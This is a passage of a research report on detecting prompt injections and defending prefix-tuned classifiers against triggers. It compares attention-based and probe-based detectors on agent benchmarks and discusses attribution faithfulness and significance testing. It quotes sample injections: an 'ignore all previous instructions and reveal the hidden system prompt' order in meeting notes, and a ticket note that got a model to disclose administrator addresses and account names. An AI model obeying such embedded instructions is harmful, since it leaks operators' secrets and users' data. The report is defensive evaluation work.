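The full formula has a small extra term to stabilise the division. The suspicion score is the weighted sum of the focus scores. Attention Tracker in effect gives every selected head the same weight and all others zero. AttnDA gives a positive weight to a head whose focus on the instruction rises during an attack, so it can use that head too.

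The table shows AUROCs averaged over the five models. "Synthetic" means the training data came from the 30-sentence procedure, and "own" means it came from other examples in the same dataset.

| Test data | Attention Tracker, synthetic | AttnDA, synthetic | Attention Tracker, own | AttnDA, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (single messages) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
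| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Attention Tracker's average on AgentDojo was 0.57, close to random guessing. AgentDojo inputs were much longer than those in deepset, and the focus scores of attacks and harmless inputs largely overlapped. Using AgentDojo data to choose the attention heads barely helped.

AttnDA reached 0.94 using the same attention weights, so length isn't the whole explanation. In Qwen2-1.5B, 41.7% of heads attended more to the user's instruction during AgentDojo attacks, and Attention Tracker's selection rule discards all of these heads. On deepset and LLMail-Inject, almost all the weight went to heads that shifted away from the instruction, as Hung and colleagues describe. The distraction effect therefore seems real for simple injections, but it isn't a general property of successful or attempted attacks.

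Judging AttnDA by its score of 0.94 would overstate its advantage. It did slightly worse than Attention Tracker on deepset and LLMail-Inject, and it scored only 0.62 to 0.65 on AgentDojo when trained on any of the other datasets. An operator who wants to use it for an agent therefore needs training examples of attacks on that agent or a very similar one.

The evidence on AgentDojo is also thin, since memory limits restricted the test to 51 samples. Even if half of these were attacks and half were harmless inputs, sampling error could move the AUROC about 0.16 in either direction from a true value of 0.5. The scores of four of the models (0.39, 0.50, 0.53 and 0.59) are therefore compatible with guessing, while Gemma 2's 0.83 is not. The 41.7% is uncertain too, because about a quarter of the heads didn't reliably keep the same direction when the training data were resampled. It still seems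 safe to conclude that near-perfect detection on single messages doesn't carry over to agents, since the gap between 0.97 and 0.57 is far too large to be sampling error.

The other two datasets also have limits. InjecAgent provided only 16 harmless inputs to compare with 992 attacks. For LLMail-Inject, a language model created the harmless emails by deleting the injected text from the attacks. This produces good pairs of clean and attacked emails, but the attacked email is always longer, and extra length alone can lower the focus score.

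### Noticing injected text and following it

A model's internal state can contain clear signs of an injected instruction even when the model ignores it, while an inconspicuous instruction may control the answer. A single AUROC for all attacks therefore mixes detecting that an instruction is present with detecting that it affects the answer. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) separates the two by dividing attacks according to what the model did.

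The researchers tested 2,000 attacks on each of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, with 1,000 harmless inputs in the same format for comparison. Each input gave the trusted task first, then the external content. A language model judged every response twice, with a further check for disagreements and doubtful cases. An attack counted as successful only if the model followed the injected instructions, not if it just quoted them or warned about them. 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma.

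In one failed attack on Qwen, meeting notes contained an order to ignore all previous instructions and reveal the hidden system prompt. Qwen refused and summarised the meeting. In a successful attack, a support ticket about travel claims contained an internal note asking for administrator addresses and default account names instead of a summary, and Qwen supplied them. The first injection is much easier to recognise, which may make it easier to reject.

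Gupta and Tembey compared five detection methods, none of them trained on whether attacks succeeded. The AUROCs compare each group of attacks with the same harmless inputs:

| Method | What it measures | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Attention on the task and on the external content | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
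| Exposure probe | Signs in an agent's internal state that it has just read an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role Confusion | How far the model represents external content as a system message | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-Lens | Concepts such as "injection" or "fraud" in the internal state | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | Signs at the last prompt token that the input contains an injection | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

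On both models, Attention Tracker was best at detecting the attacks that worked and much weaker on those that failed. PIShield showed the opposite pattern. Gupta and Tembey suggest that PIShield and J-Lens respond to the presence of an injection, which may be most obvious when the model is about to reject it. Attention Tracker measures something closer to influence, because a model has to draw on the injected text to follow it. Hung and colleagues had earlier found that attack types with higher success rates took more attention away from the instruction.

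The training target alone doesn't determine which pattern a method shows. The exposure probe was trained to detect whether the attack text was present, regardless of what the agent did next, but it ranked successful attacks higher than failed ones on both models. This result is hard to interpret because the probe was originally trained on data from AgentDojo, and Gupta and Tembey applied it to a different input format.

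Other work supports the distinction more directly. Gupta and Tembey cite BASIS, in which Qin and colleagues trained one detector for the presence of an injection and another for a breach, where the model follows the injection. The presence detector had an AUROC of 1.000 for finding injections, but only 0.707 for telling which of them would cause a breach. The breach detector reached 0.953 on that second task. Gupta and Tembey also cite Dong and colleagues, who examined 634 agent steps in which their probe had correctly flagged an injection. In 47.0% of these steps, the model explicitly mentioned the risk but then took no defensive action.

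An overall AUROC also depends on how many of the attacks succeed. Attention Tracker's overall AUROC on Qwen was 0.794, the average of 0.949 for the 40% of attacks that succeeded and 0.691 for the 60% that failed, weighted by those shares. Weaker attacks would succeed less often, so the same detector would score lower on the same model. The AgentDojo tests didn't separate attacks by outcome, so failed attacks might explain some of the poor results there. They are unlikely to explain all of them, because the 0.57 measured there is lower than Attention Tracker's score for failed attacks alone on either of the newer models.

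Successful and failed attacks may also differ in length, wording or source, and any of these could affect attention. Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions, which added a sentence presenting the injected instruction as authoritative. That sentence might attract attention whether or not the model obeys the instruction. However, these versions made up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma and only 7% on Qwen, yet the gap between successful and failed attacks was about 0.25 on both. The added sentence is therefore probably not the main cause of the gap. The results come from only two models of similar size and one input format.

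Low attention on the attacker's text is weaker evidence than high attention. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, found that attack text placed in front of a request can succeed while drawing little attention in the later layers, although it draws more in the earlier ones. Yang and Liu also put their triggers in front, and their scores use only the final layer, so a trigger with a low DoD may still have changed the answer through the earlier layers.

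A more direct way to test influence is to change the input and see whether the output changes. For a known trigger, this means comparing the outputs on the clean and attacked inputs. For agents, a defence called MELON runs each step a second time with the user's request hidden. If the agent still makes the same tool call, the call probably came from the external data. This doubles the computation, but it doesn't depend on choosing the right heads or layers.

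## Reading agreement and distraction together

Yang and Liu measured agreement and distraction on one model, with and without a defence against triggers. At one setting, the defence improved both. At another, it lowered distraction by almost as much but made agreement worse.

### A defence that works at test time

The model under attack was GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, with a prefix tuned on film reviews from the SST-2 dataset. Yang and Liu wanted to protect the model without retraining it or the prefix.

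Yang and Liu started from the fact that the model always reads the same marker just before it produces a label. They explain in a plain-language summary that a wrong label must therefore come from the activations at that position, which are the vectors each layer computes from everything before it. If the defence can bring those activations back to normal, the model should produce the right label.

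To define "normal", they ran the training reviews through the model and kept the output-position activations of the reviews that it classified correctly. They then applied principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. For each layer j this gives a matrix Qⱼ that projects an activation onto those directions. Whatever the projection leaves over counts as error:

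L = Σⱼ ‖ hⱼ − hⱼQⱼ ‖

Here hⱼ is the activation at the output position in layer j, and the sum covers the lowest N layers. Suppose each activation had only two numbers and the correct activations all lay along the horizontal axis. An activation of (3, 4) would have an error of 4, and (3, 0) would have none.

At test time, the defence adds a second set of vectors to the tuned prefix. These vectors start at zero, and the system adjusts them for each batch of incoming reviews to reduce L. The original prefix and GPT-2 stay fixed. The adjustment doesn't use the correct labels or any attribution scores, so any change in agreement or distraction is a by-product of reducing L.

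With N = 3, accuracy under triggers rose from 5.05% to 85.72%, and accuracy on clean reviews stayed at about 92.5%. The gains against the other four attacks were smaller, with accuracies between 44.65% and 58.54%. Yang and Liu also tried a more familiar remedy, training the prefix on reviews whose word vectors they had shifted slightly in the most damaging direction. This did not help against triggers, where accuracy was 4.88%, but adding the test-time defence to that prefix raised accuracy to 91.87%.

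Part of the gain depends on handling reviews in batches. Accuracy under triggers was 73.09% with one review at a time and 84.73% with two. Attacked reviews in a batch share the same disturbance, which may make it easier to correct. A deployed classifier would receive a mixture of texts. In one such test, half the reviews had triggers and half had TextBugger edits. Applied to single reviews with the more robust prefix, the defence raised accuracy from 18.12% to 70.04%. However, Yang and Liu had chosen the learning rate on development reviews with triggers, so the defence was already partly tuned to them.

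The number of layers adjusted, N, matters mostly for triggers. Against edits inside the review, every N up to 15 worked about equally well. Against triggers, N = 3 was clearly better than any larger value, including N = 24, which adjusts every layer. For example, when the trigger "lifts mates who" was placed before the review "it 's just filler.", the undefended model classified the review as positive. The classification was still positive with N = 24 but returned to negative with N = 3.

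### The two sets of scores

These are the dataset averages under triggers, in per cent:

| System | Distraction (cDoD) | Agreement (cRoE) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.67 | 48.05 |
| Defence with N = 24 | 62.06 | 34.60 |
| Defence with N = 3 | 61.68 | 71.63 |

The two settings reduced distraction by nearly the same amount, 5.6 and 6.0 points, so distraction alone would not distinguish them. Their agreement scores differed by 37 points, with one well below the undefended model and the other well above it.

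Absolute cDoD scores are harder to interpret than the differences between them. Three randomly ranked trigger tokens would score about 78% when 30 tokens are visible, or 74% if ranks start at zero. The lowest possible chance score is 68.75%, at the first word of the review with ranks starting at zero. All three systems scored below that, so even in the undefended model, the best trigger token ranked lower on average than it would have in a random ordering.

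The trigger was not harmless, since the model got 95% of the labels wrong. A more likely explanation is that most positions concern the next word of the review, and nearby words usually matter more for that than three words at the front. The trigger could dominate at the output position and still have a modest average. But the result is evidence against describing the undefended model as distracted throughout the text. Without a random-prefix control, it's also unclear how much of the 67.67 comes from the attacker's choice of words.

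All of this assumes the code ranked the tokens correctly. If it applied argsort only once, as in the printed formula, the first column of the table provides no evidence about distraction.

Agreement also depends on whose clean ranking serves as the reference. Yang and Liu describe success as ranking first the token that the undefended model ranks first on clean text. If cRoE uses that reference for all three systems, the 34.60 at N = 24 could arise because the trigger still disturbs the defended model's rankings or because the added vectors change them even without a trigger. Running the defended model on clean reviews would separate these explanations. A new study should probably report agreement with both the defended model's own clean ranking and the undefended model's.

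### Why one can improve while the other gets worse

"lifts mates who this is so bad." has eight tokens, three of them from the trigger. Suppose "bad" was the top token in the clean review. These invented rankings, all for a single position, reproduce the pattern in the published scores:

| System | Tokens, most important first | Distraction | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | bad, **lifts**, so, **who**, **mates**, this, ".", is | 7/8 | 1 |
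| Defence A | this, ".", **lifts**, bad, **who**, so, **mates**, is | 6/8 | 0 |
| Defence B | bad, so, ".", this, is, **who**, **lifts**, **mates** | 3/8 | 1 |

Defence A pushes "lifts" down one place, so distraction falls. But it does so by moving "this" and the full stop to the top, and "bad" drops to fourth. Defence B keeps "bad" first and puts the whole trigger at the bottom.

Distraction depends on how many of the review's tokens rank above the highest-ranked trigger token. If b review tokens do, out of n visible tokens, distraction at that position is (n − b)/n. Agreement depends on which token ranks first. Distraction determines agreement only when b = 0. A trigger token then ranks first, so distraction is 1 and agreement is 0. If b is 1 or more, the top token comes from the review and can be the right one or a wrong one.

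For averages over many positions, this link is almost always too weak to matter. Every position where a trigger token isn't first lowers the average distraction by at least 1/n of that position's share. If n tokens were visible at every position, it would follow that

agreement ≤ n × (1 − distraction)

With 30 tokens and a distraction score of 0.98, agreement can be at most 0.60. At 0.96, the formula gives a maximum of 1.2, which sets no limit because agreement cannot exceed 1. Distraction scores between 0.61 and 0.68 are therefore compatible with any level of agreement.

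A position that agrees can't have a trigger token in first place, so the agreement rate limits how often trigger tokens can come first. With N = 3, about 72% of positions agreed, so a trigger token came first at no more than about 28% of positions (slightly more after correcting the wrong divisor in the printed formula). With N = 24, the limit is looser, at about 65%. The published averages don't show whether the extra disagreement at N = 24 came from trigger tokens or from other words of the review, though the lower distraction suggests it came from other words.

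Reporting the share of positions at which a trigger token ranks first would settle this. Each position would then fall into one of three groups, according to whether its top token is the original one, a trigger token or some other token. The three shares add up to 1, and computing them requires no further runs of the model.

Low distraction does not have to come at the expense of high agreement, since defence B has both and N = 3 improved both in practice. But three systems are too few to show how the two measures usually move together. From no defence to N = 24, both fell, while from no defence to N = 3, distraction fell and agreement rose. Two of the three systems are also settings of the same method, tested on one model and one collection of reviews.

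### When an explanation ought to change

The main objection to treating high agreement as good, as this report has so far, is that an accurate explanation should change when an attack changes the model's answer. The objection concerns faithfulness, which the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's own reasoning. High agreement can come from a method that doesn't depend on what the model is doing. For example, a method that always ranked the last word of the review first would have perfect agreement on any model, with any trigger placed before the review, but would be useless as an explanation.

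Many researchers nevertheless treat stability as a sign of faithfulness. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, describes a test by Ding and Koehn that rates a method as more faithful if its importance scores stay the same under controlled changes to the input. Changed scores count against the method because they are interpreted as a reaction to irrelevant variation.

Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, give this view a precise form. They assume that similar inputs with the same output should have similar explanations, and they define the fragility of an attribution A at a text s as

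k(s) = max d[A(s̃), A(s)] / dₛ(s̃, s)

where the maximum is over nearby texts s̃ that get the same label. The top of the fraction is the distance between the two sets of scores and the bottom is the distance between the two texts, so a large change in the explanation counts for more if a reader would hardly notice the edit.

One of their examples is the sentence "press the delete key." Changing "press" to "hit" did not change the predicted label, which had a confidence of 0.95, but the correlation between the old and new scores was −0.05. The meaning barely changed, and k was 30. Changing "press" to "newspaper" gave a correlation of 0.6 and a much larger change in meaning, so k was only 1.1.

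The first reply to the objection is that this definition excludes triggers that flip the label. Zhang and colleagues follow the same principle when they restrict the flip rate to unchanged labels.

A model can give the same label before and after an input change but reason differently. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, point out that with two labels, a model that guessed at random would repeat its answer half the time. They also tested a model whose first part selects about 20% of the words in a review and whose second part labels the review from those words alone. If the selected words change, the label must rest on different evidence, so the model's reasons are partly visible without an attribution method.

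Ju and colleagues then searched for near-synonyms that would change the selection as much as possible without changing the label. With 10% of the words replaced, 31.8% of the reviews had a version in which none of the selected words matched the original selection. With 20% replaced, 50.5% did. Synonyms counted as matches, so the replacements don't account for the mismatch.

These are worst cases found by a program's search, and ordinary edits would presumably have this effect less often. The model also selects only about two words in a ten-word review, so a small change in the selection can remove all overlap. Still, the experiment shows that when the scores change and the label doesn't, the attribution method isn't necessarily at fault. Changing "press" to "hit" may well have altered what the classifier relied on, in which case the new scores were right.

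Ju and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the problem. One is to test attribution methods on models that have been hardened against attack, which should process similar texts in more similar ways. The other is to drop low-confidence predictions, which the model is more likely to have reached haphazardly. The second takes little effort and seems worth doing, but it would not have excluded the example above, where the classifier was confident both times.

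Comparing only reviews that kept their label also selects the easier cases. For the undefended model, as noted earlier, at most about one review in eight kept its label. With N = 3, accuracy was 92.59% on clean reviews and 85.72% under triggers, so at least 78% of reviews kept their label.

### Testing a defence instead of a method

The second reply is that the objection applies to claims about attribution methods, whereas Yang and Liu were making a claim about a defence. They used the same method for all three systems. If that method is reasonably faithful, the undefended model's 48.05 reflects a real change in how the model handled the text once the trigger was added, rather than a defect in the method. The clean top token is a natural reference for judging whether the defence restores the model's earlier behaviour.

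Another reason the objection has little force against cRoE in particular is that a flipped label changes what is being explained only at the output position. At every other position, the next word is the same with and without the trigger. But this also means that cRoE mostly measures something other than the reasons for the label. The "filler" example has the same weakness. Yang and Liu note that with N = 3 the model gave high importance to "filler" after reading the full stop, which comes before the question and the marker that lead to the label.

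Yang and Liu's results for edits inside the review suggest that a defence can work well without returning to the clean top token, which is another limitation of using that token as a reference. After TextBugger turned "one from the heart." into "One from te hart .", the defence spread the final layer's attention almost evenly over the tokens. Yang and Liu compare this to a model that averages its words and so no longer concentrates on a corrupted token such as "te". Both N = 3 and N = 24 gave the right answer without singling out any word. Attention is a poor guide to importance, but a defence that works this way could be accurate and still have low agreement.

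### How good is the clean top token?

The reference is reliable only if the attribution on the clean text is, and there is evidence that it often isn't. *ICE* (2026) compares the words that an attribution picks out with words chosen at random. The attribution did worse than the random choice in 18 of 56 word-deletion tests on English text. Most of these cases involved gradient-based scores, which ranked function words at the start of the sentence highest and missed the content that mattered for the task. If the attribution on the clean text "this is so bad." ranks "this" first, a defence gets full credit for restoring "this" and none for ranking "bad" first.

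The results also varied by dataset. In one set of tests in *ICE*, attention scores on GPT-2 had a win rate of 60.6% against random choices on SST-2, but 44.0% on longer film reviews. A method that works on one kind of text may therefore not work on another, even with the same model. None of these tests covered Yang and Liu's combination of gradients and attention, which could be better or worse than either alone.

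Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, designed a test for left-to-right models. To avoid the odd text that deletion leaves, they masked the highest-ranked tokens and had a second language model fill the gaps with fluent text meant to flip the label. The fewer tokens this took, the more faithful they judged the attribution. They began with 10% of the tokens and stopped at 50% even if the label had not flipped.

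These are the average shares of tokens masked for the Gemma 2B model on SST-2, using the same model to fill the gaps:

| How the tokens were ranked | Trained on the task | General instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 33.5% | 41.4% |
| Erasing one token at a time | 35.5% | 40.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7% | 44.7% |
| At random | 44.6% | 44.8% |

Integrated gradients did no better than chance on either version, though a ranking no better than chance could still be highly stable. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five steps to approximate the integral, which is very coarse, so the test may be unfair to the method. The erasure method, a close relative of leave-one-out, beat random ranking on both, although its advantage shrank from about nine points to four on the general model. On news topics with the general model, no method consistently beat random ranking.

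*ICE* tested three models and found no correlation between an attribution's match with human explanations and its faithfulness, so whether the clean top token makes sense to a person is not a reliable check on it. The two can differ because a model may ignore text that a person would consider essential. Ju and colleagues trained a reading-comprehension model on passages, questions and answer options, then blanked out the questions. The model gave the same answer as before on 64.0% of the items. A faithful attribution for many of those answers would give the question almost no importance, which would look like an obvious mistake to a human reader.

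Removing words and measuring the loss of confidence is a better check, but it tends to favour methods that work the same way. Ju and colleagues compared leave-one-out with Marg, which replaces a word with likely alternatives and averages the results. Deleting the top 20% of words lowered confidence by 0.541 for leave-one-out's choices and 0.477 for Marg's. Replacing those words with plausible ones instead lowered it more for Marg's choices (0.391) than for leave-one-out's (0.378). A top token that passes both kinds of test deserves more trust than one that passes only the test most like its own method.

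When two tokens have nearly equal attributions, their order can change even if the attribution method is faithful. Caraker and colleagues made ten slightly different versions of a sentiment model by adding small random changes to its weights. Of 59 pairs of neighbouring tokens, 88% changed order in more than a tenth of the comparisons, and "extremely" and "poor" changed order in half of them. A test-time defence also changes the model slightly, so some loss of agreement is likely even if the defence works perfectly. Requiring a margin between the top two tokens' attributions would remove much of this loss.

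Neither reply fully answers the objection. Comparing only reviews whose labels stay the same works better for harmless edits, which change few labels. For triggers, it seems better to keep all the reviews, use the top token from the clean text as a reference, and first check on clean text that the attribution does better than choosing words at random. No check of this kind is conclusive, since *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that the available tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

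### The four combinations

Once those checks are done, agreement and distraction are most informative when read together. Each should be called high or low relative to its value under random prefixes of the same length on the same model. It also helps to look at label accuracy, since the model can be right or wrong in any of the four combinations of high and low.

| Agreement | Distraction | What it suggests | What to check next |
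|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The trigger has little effect on the ranking. If the labels are also right, the model probably ignores it. If they are wrong, the method is missing the trigger's influence. | Whether the attribution beats a random choice of words on clean text |
| High | High | The original top word stays first, with a trigger token close behind. | The gap between the two scores, and the result at the output position alone |
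| Low | Low | Other words of the review have replaced the top word, as probably happened with N = 24. The cause may be near-ties, a side effect of the defence or influence that the scores don't capture. | The defended model's ranking on clean text, and how far the clean top word led the runner-up |
| Low | High | Trigger tokens have probably taken first place in many cases. If the labels flipped, this is what a faithful attribution should show. | How often a trigger token actually ranks first |

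## Testing whether one system is more stable than another

Suppose an analyst adds the same trigger to the start of 200 reviews. The top token changes on 90 of them under system A and on 60 under system B, so the flip rates are 0.45 and 0.30. System B looks more stable, but another 200 reviews might have given a smaller difference or none. A significance test estimates how likely a difference at least this large would be if the two systems were equally stable and only the choice of reviews separated them.

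The two totals aren't enough for the best test. The analyst also needs to know how often the top token changed under both systems on the same review:

| | B: same top token | B: top token changed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: same top token | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| A: top token changed | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap imitates the collection of new data by drawing repeatedly from the data at hand. The paired version draws the same reviews for both systems each time:

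1. For each review, write 1 if the top token changed and 0 if it didn't, and subtract B's result from A's. The difference is 1 for 40 reviews, −1 for 10 and 0 for the other 150, and the average is 0.15.
2. Draw 200 reviews at random from the 200, putting each one back before the next draw. Some reviews will appear several times and others not at all. Average their differences. If the draw contains 46 reviews on which only A's top token changed and 8 on which only B's did, the average is 38/200, or 0.19.
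3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Sort the 10,000 averages and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range that remains is the 95% interval, here about 0.08 to 0.22.

The same steps work for Recognition of the Essential token and Degree of Distraction, with each review's score in place of the 1 or 0.

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two systems were equally stable. One way to estimate it is to double the share of resampled averages at or below zero, which allows for a difference in either direction. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which describes a statistics library for model evaluations, instead subtracts the observed average from every difference, so that the two systems are equal on average, and then counts how often resampling produces a gap as large as the observed one. In the example, almost certainly none of the 10,000 resamples would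 produce a gap that large. The p-value would then be below about 1/10,001, the smallest value that 10,000 resamples can support, rather than zero.

This bootstrap test comes from machine translation. Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, needed a test for BLEU, a score based on the overlap of word sequences between a system's translations and reference translations. BLEU is computed over a whole test set rather than averaged over sentences, so the usual formulas for the error of an average don't apply. The bootstrap only requires recomputing the score on each resample. Koehn declared one system better "with 95% statistical significance" if it scored higher in 95% of the resamples. This criterion is one-sided, and the two-sided equivalent requires a system to score higher in 97.5% of the resamples.

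The bootstrap assumes that resampling one test set is about as good as collecting new test sets. Koehn checked this with 100 test sets of 300 sentences each, taken from a collection of 30,000. For 97 of the 100 sets, the 95% interval contained the score on the full collection.

Pairing helps because some reviews are unstable under both systems. If the two systems' results were unrelated, the top token would change under both on about 27 of the 200 reviews, but in the example it changes under both on 50. Testing both systems on the same reviews cancels much of this shared instability. Using a separate sample for each system would widen the interval to about 0.06 to 0.24, and it would take roughly 400 reviews per system to match the precision of the paired test with 200.

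For the same reason, checking whether the two systems' separate intervals overlap is a poor substitute for a test. Suppose A's top token had changed on 80 reviews instead of 90, with 50 of them again shared with B. The separate intervals would overlap, at 0.33 to 0.47 for A and 0.24 to 0.36 for B, but the paired interval for the difference would be 0.04 to 0.16, which excludes zero.

### McNemar's test and other alternatives

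For yes-or-no results there is a simpler test. The 150 reviews on which both systems gave the same result say nothing about which is more stable, so McNemar's test uses only the other 50. If the systems were equally stable, each of these 50 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b reviews on which only A's top token changed and c on which only B's did, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 10)² / 50 = 18

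which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00002.

The formula is an approximation, but an exact version calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly. Chandrahas's library uses the exact version when fewer than 25 results differ. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared several versions and the paired bootstrap on simulated data with 500 questions. All of them had false-positive rates within 1.1 percentage points of the intended 5%, and the exact test missed slightly more real differences than the others.

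The choice between the approximate and exact tests matters only when the p-value is near the significance threshold. On the HellaSwag benchmark, two models differed by 0.46 points over 10,042 questions, and Kotawala found p = 0.049 with the approximate test and 0.054 with the exact one. It would be unwise to base a conclusion on which side of 0.05 such a result falls.

McNemar's test can't handle graded scores. For these, a paired t-test is an alternative to the bootstrap, because cRoE and cDoD, unlike BLEU, are plain averages over texts. Another is a permutation test, which repeatedly flips the sign of each review's difference at random and counts how often the average is as large as the observed one. With several hundred texts, these methods should nearly always lead to the same conclusion, and using any of them is better than not testing. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation*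 (2022) cites a survey by Marie and colleagues of 769 machine-translation papers, in which fewer than 30% of the recent ones used a significance test.

### What "p below 0.001" covers in Yang and Liu's results

Yang and Liu report p < 0.001 for four comparisons. Both settings of their defence had lower distraction than the undefended model, and the N = 3 setting had higher agreement than either the undefended model or the N = 24 setting. They followed Koehn and bootstrapped the scores of the individual reviews, but they don't say whether each draw used the same reviews for both systems.

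That omission probably doesn't matter. The development set had 872 reviews, and each agreement score lies between 0 and 1 (apart from the small error in the divisor). Even with the most unfavourable spread of scores, the 24-point gain in agreement at N = 3 and the 13-point fall at N = 24 would both be far larger than chance would explain. Yang and Liu don't mark the fall as significant in either direction. The differences in distraction are smaller, at about six points, but an unpaired test would still give p < 0.001 if the standard deviation of the reviews' scores were below about 0.36. Scores that average over many positions almost certainly vary less than that.

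The more important limit is that Yang and Liu resampled only the reviews. Their p-values therefore describe how the result would vary with new reviews of the same kind, but not with new triggers or a newly trained model. The comparison used only two triggers, one for each class, and both would favour the same system half of the time by chance alone.

The opening example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the difference between A and B varies from one trigger to another with a standard deviation of 0.10. This is an invented figure, but not an extreme one given how much triggers can differ in effect. Adding this variation to the variation between reviews gives these approximate 95% intervals for the difference of 0.15:

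| What varies | Interval |
|---|---|
| Reviews only | 0.08 to 0.22 |
| Reviews and triggers, with ten triggers | 0.06 to 0.24 |
| Reviews and triggers, with two triggers | 0.00 to 0.30 |

More reviews would barely narrow the last interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the triggers. To support a claim about triggers in general, a study should compute the difference between the systems for each trigger and use those differences as its data points. If the same system is more stable under all six of six independently found triggers, a two-sided sign test gives p = 0.03. Reaching p < 0.001 would require the same result on eleven out of eleven triggers.

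The same applies to training runs. Yang and Liu's undefended model and both versions of their defence use the same tuned prefix, and a run with a different random seed might respond differently. Their p-value supports the claim that the defence stabilised this model, but they would have needed to train several models to support the claim that it stabilises prefix-tuned models in general.

All the reviews in a batch also share one adjustment of the defence's extra vectors, so a poor adjustment would affect them together. Resampling single reviews does not account for this, so resampling whole batches would be safer. The differences in agreement are large enough that they would probably remain if whole batches were resampled, but the differences in distraction are harder to judge.

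### Choosing the resampling unit

Results that share a cause tend to be similar, and a bootstrap that treats them as independent gives confidence intervals that are too narrow. Koehn noticed this similarity among neighbouring sentences, which often share a topic and style. Test sets of 300 consecutive sentences had BLEU scores from 21% to 37%, while sets of 300 sentences from different parts of the collection had scores from 27% to 31%.

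Flip-rate studies have a similar problem when they change each text in several ways. Zhang and colleagues applied 18 changes to each of 200 texts, which gives 3,600 cases for every model and dataset. For BERT on long film reviews (the IMDB dataset) they report a flip rate of 0.590 with a 95% interval of 0.574 to 0.607. The standard formula for a proportion gives almost exactly this interval for 3,600 independent cases:

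0.590 ± 1.96 × √(0.590 × 0.410 / 3,600) = 0.574 to 0.606

But there were only 200 texts. If two words in a review are nearly tied for the top rank, many of the 18 changes may reverse their order, and the 18 results are then partly repeats of one fact about that review. The design effect measures how much information this costs. For m results per text with an average correlation of r between them, it is

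design effect = 1 + (m − 1) r = 1 + 17r

Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent cases, and the interval widens by a factor of the square root of the design effect. The intervals below are recalculated from the published flip rates; Zhang and colleagues do not report them.

| Correlation r | Design effect | Equivalent independent cases | BERT on IMDB | Qwen 7B on IMDB |
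|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3,600 | 0.574 to 0.606 | 0.156 to 0.180 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 1,333 | 0.564 to 0.616 | 0.148 to 0.188 |
| 0.3 | 6.1 | 590 | 0.550 to 0.630 | 0.138 to 0.198 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 379 | 0.540 to 0.640 | 0.130 to 0.206 |
| 1 | 18.0 | 200 | 0.522 to 0.658 | 0.116 to 0.220 |

The data can't reach the limit in the last row. Reaching it would require all 18 changes to have the same effect on any given text, but deleting words changed BERT's top word far more often than replacing them with synonyms did.

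The main conclusion, that the BERT-type models had higher flip rates than the larger language models, still holds. The two groups' closest flip rates on any dataset are RoBERTa's 0.282 and Llama 8B's 0.149, on short film reviews. Even at r = 1, their intervals would not overlap (0.220 to 0.344 and 0.100 to 0.198).

Some differences between model sizes are less certain. The average flip rate fell from 0.147 for Qwen 7B to 0.119 for Qwen 14B, but in an unpaired comparison that difference is significant only if r is below about 0.5. On IMDB alone, the rates of 0.168 and 0.159 do not differ significantly even if all 3,600 cases are independent. The improvement from Llama 8B to Llama 70B is larger, and its average over the three datasets is significant at any r.

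Published figures give little help in guessing r. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 when a model rated the same item ten times, so the ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Those ratings were repeats of one question, and results from 18 different changes to a text should agree less. *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared research proposals from four models, with six comparisons for each of 200 sets of papers. Resampling the 200 sets instead of the 1,200 comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27% but didn't change the ranking of the models. That widening implies an r of only about 0.05 to 0.12.

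If the data are available, the analyst can resample texts instead of guessing how strongly results from the same text are correlated. Each resample draws 200 texts with replacement and includes all 18 results for each text under both systems, which preserves the correlation within texts. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) used this approach for a similar problem. It measured how often a model that judges the safety of other models changes its verdict when someone rewords the safety policy, and it resampled the judged items, each judged under several rewordings. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how misleading context affects question answering, resampled 489 groups of related questions and used the same draws for all six models to keep the comparisons paired. It then repeated the analysis with 132 larger groups, which is a useful check when it isn't obvious which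 results belong together.

If only the overall rate is available and not the individual results, the cautious option is to use the number of input texts as the sample size. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) had 670 model outputs from 52 prompts but no record of the individual judgements, so it computed the interval with a sample size of 52.

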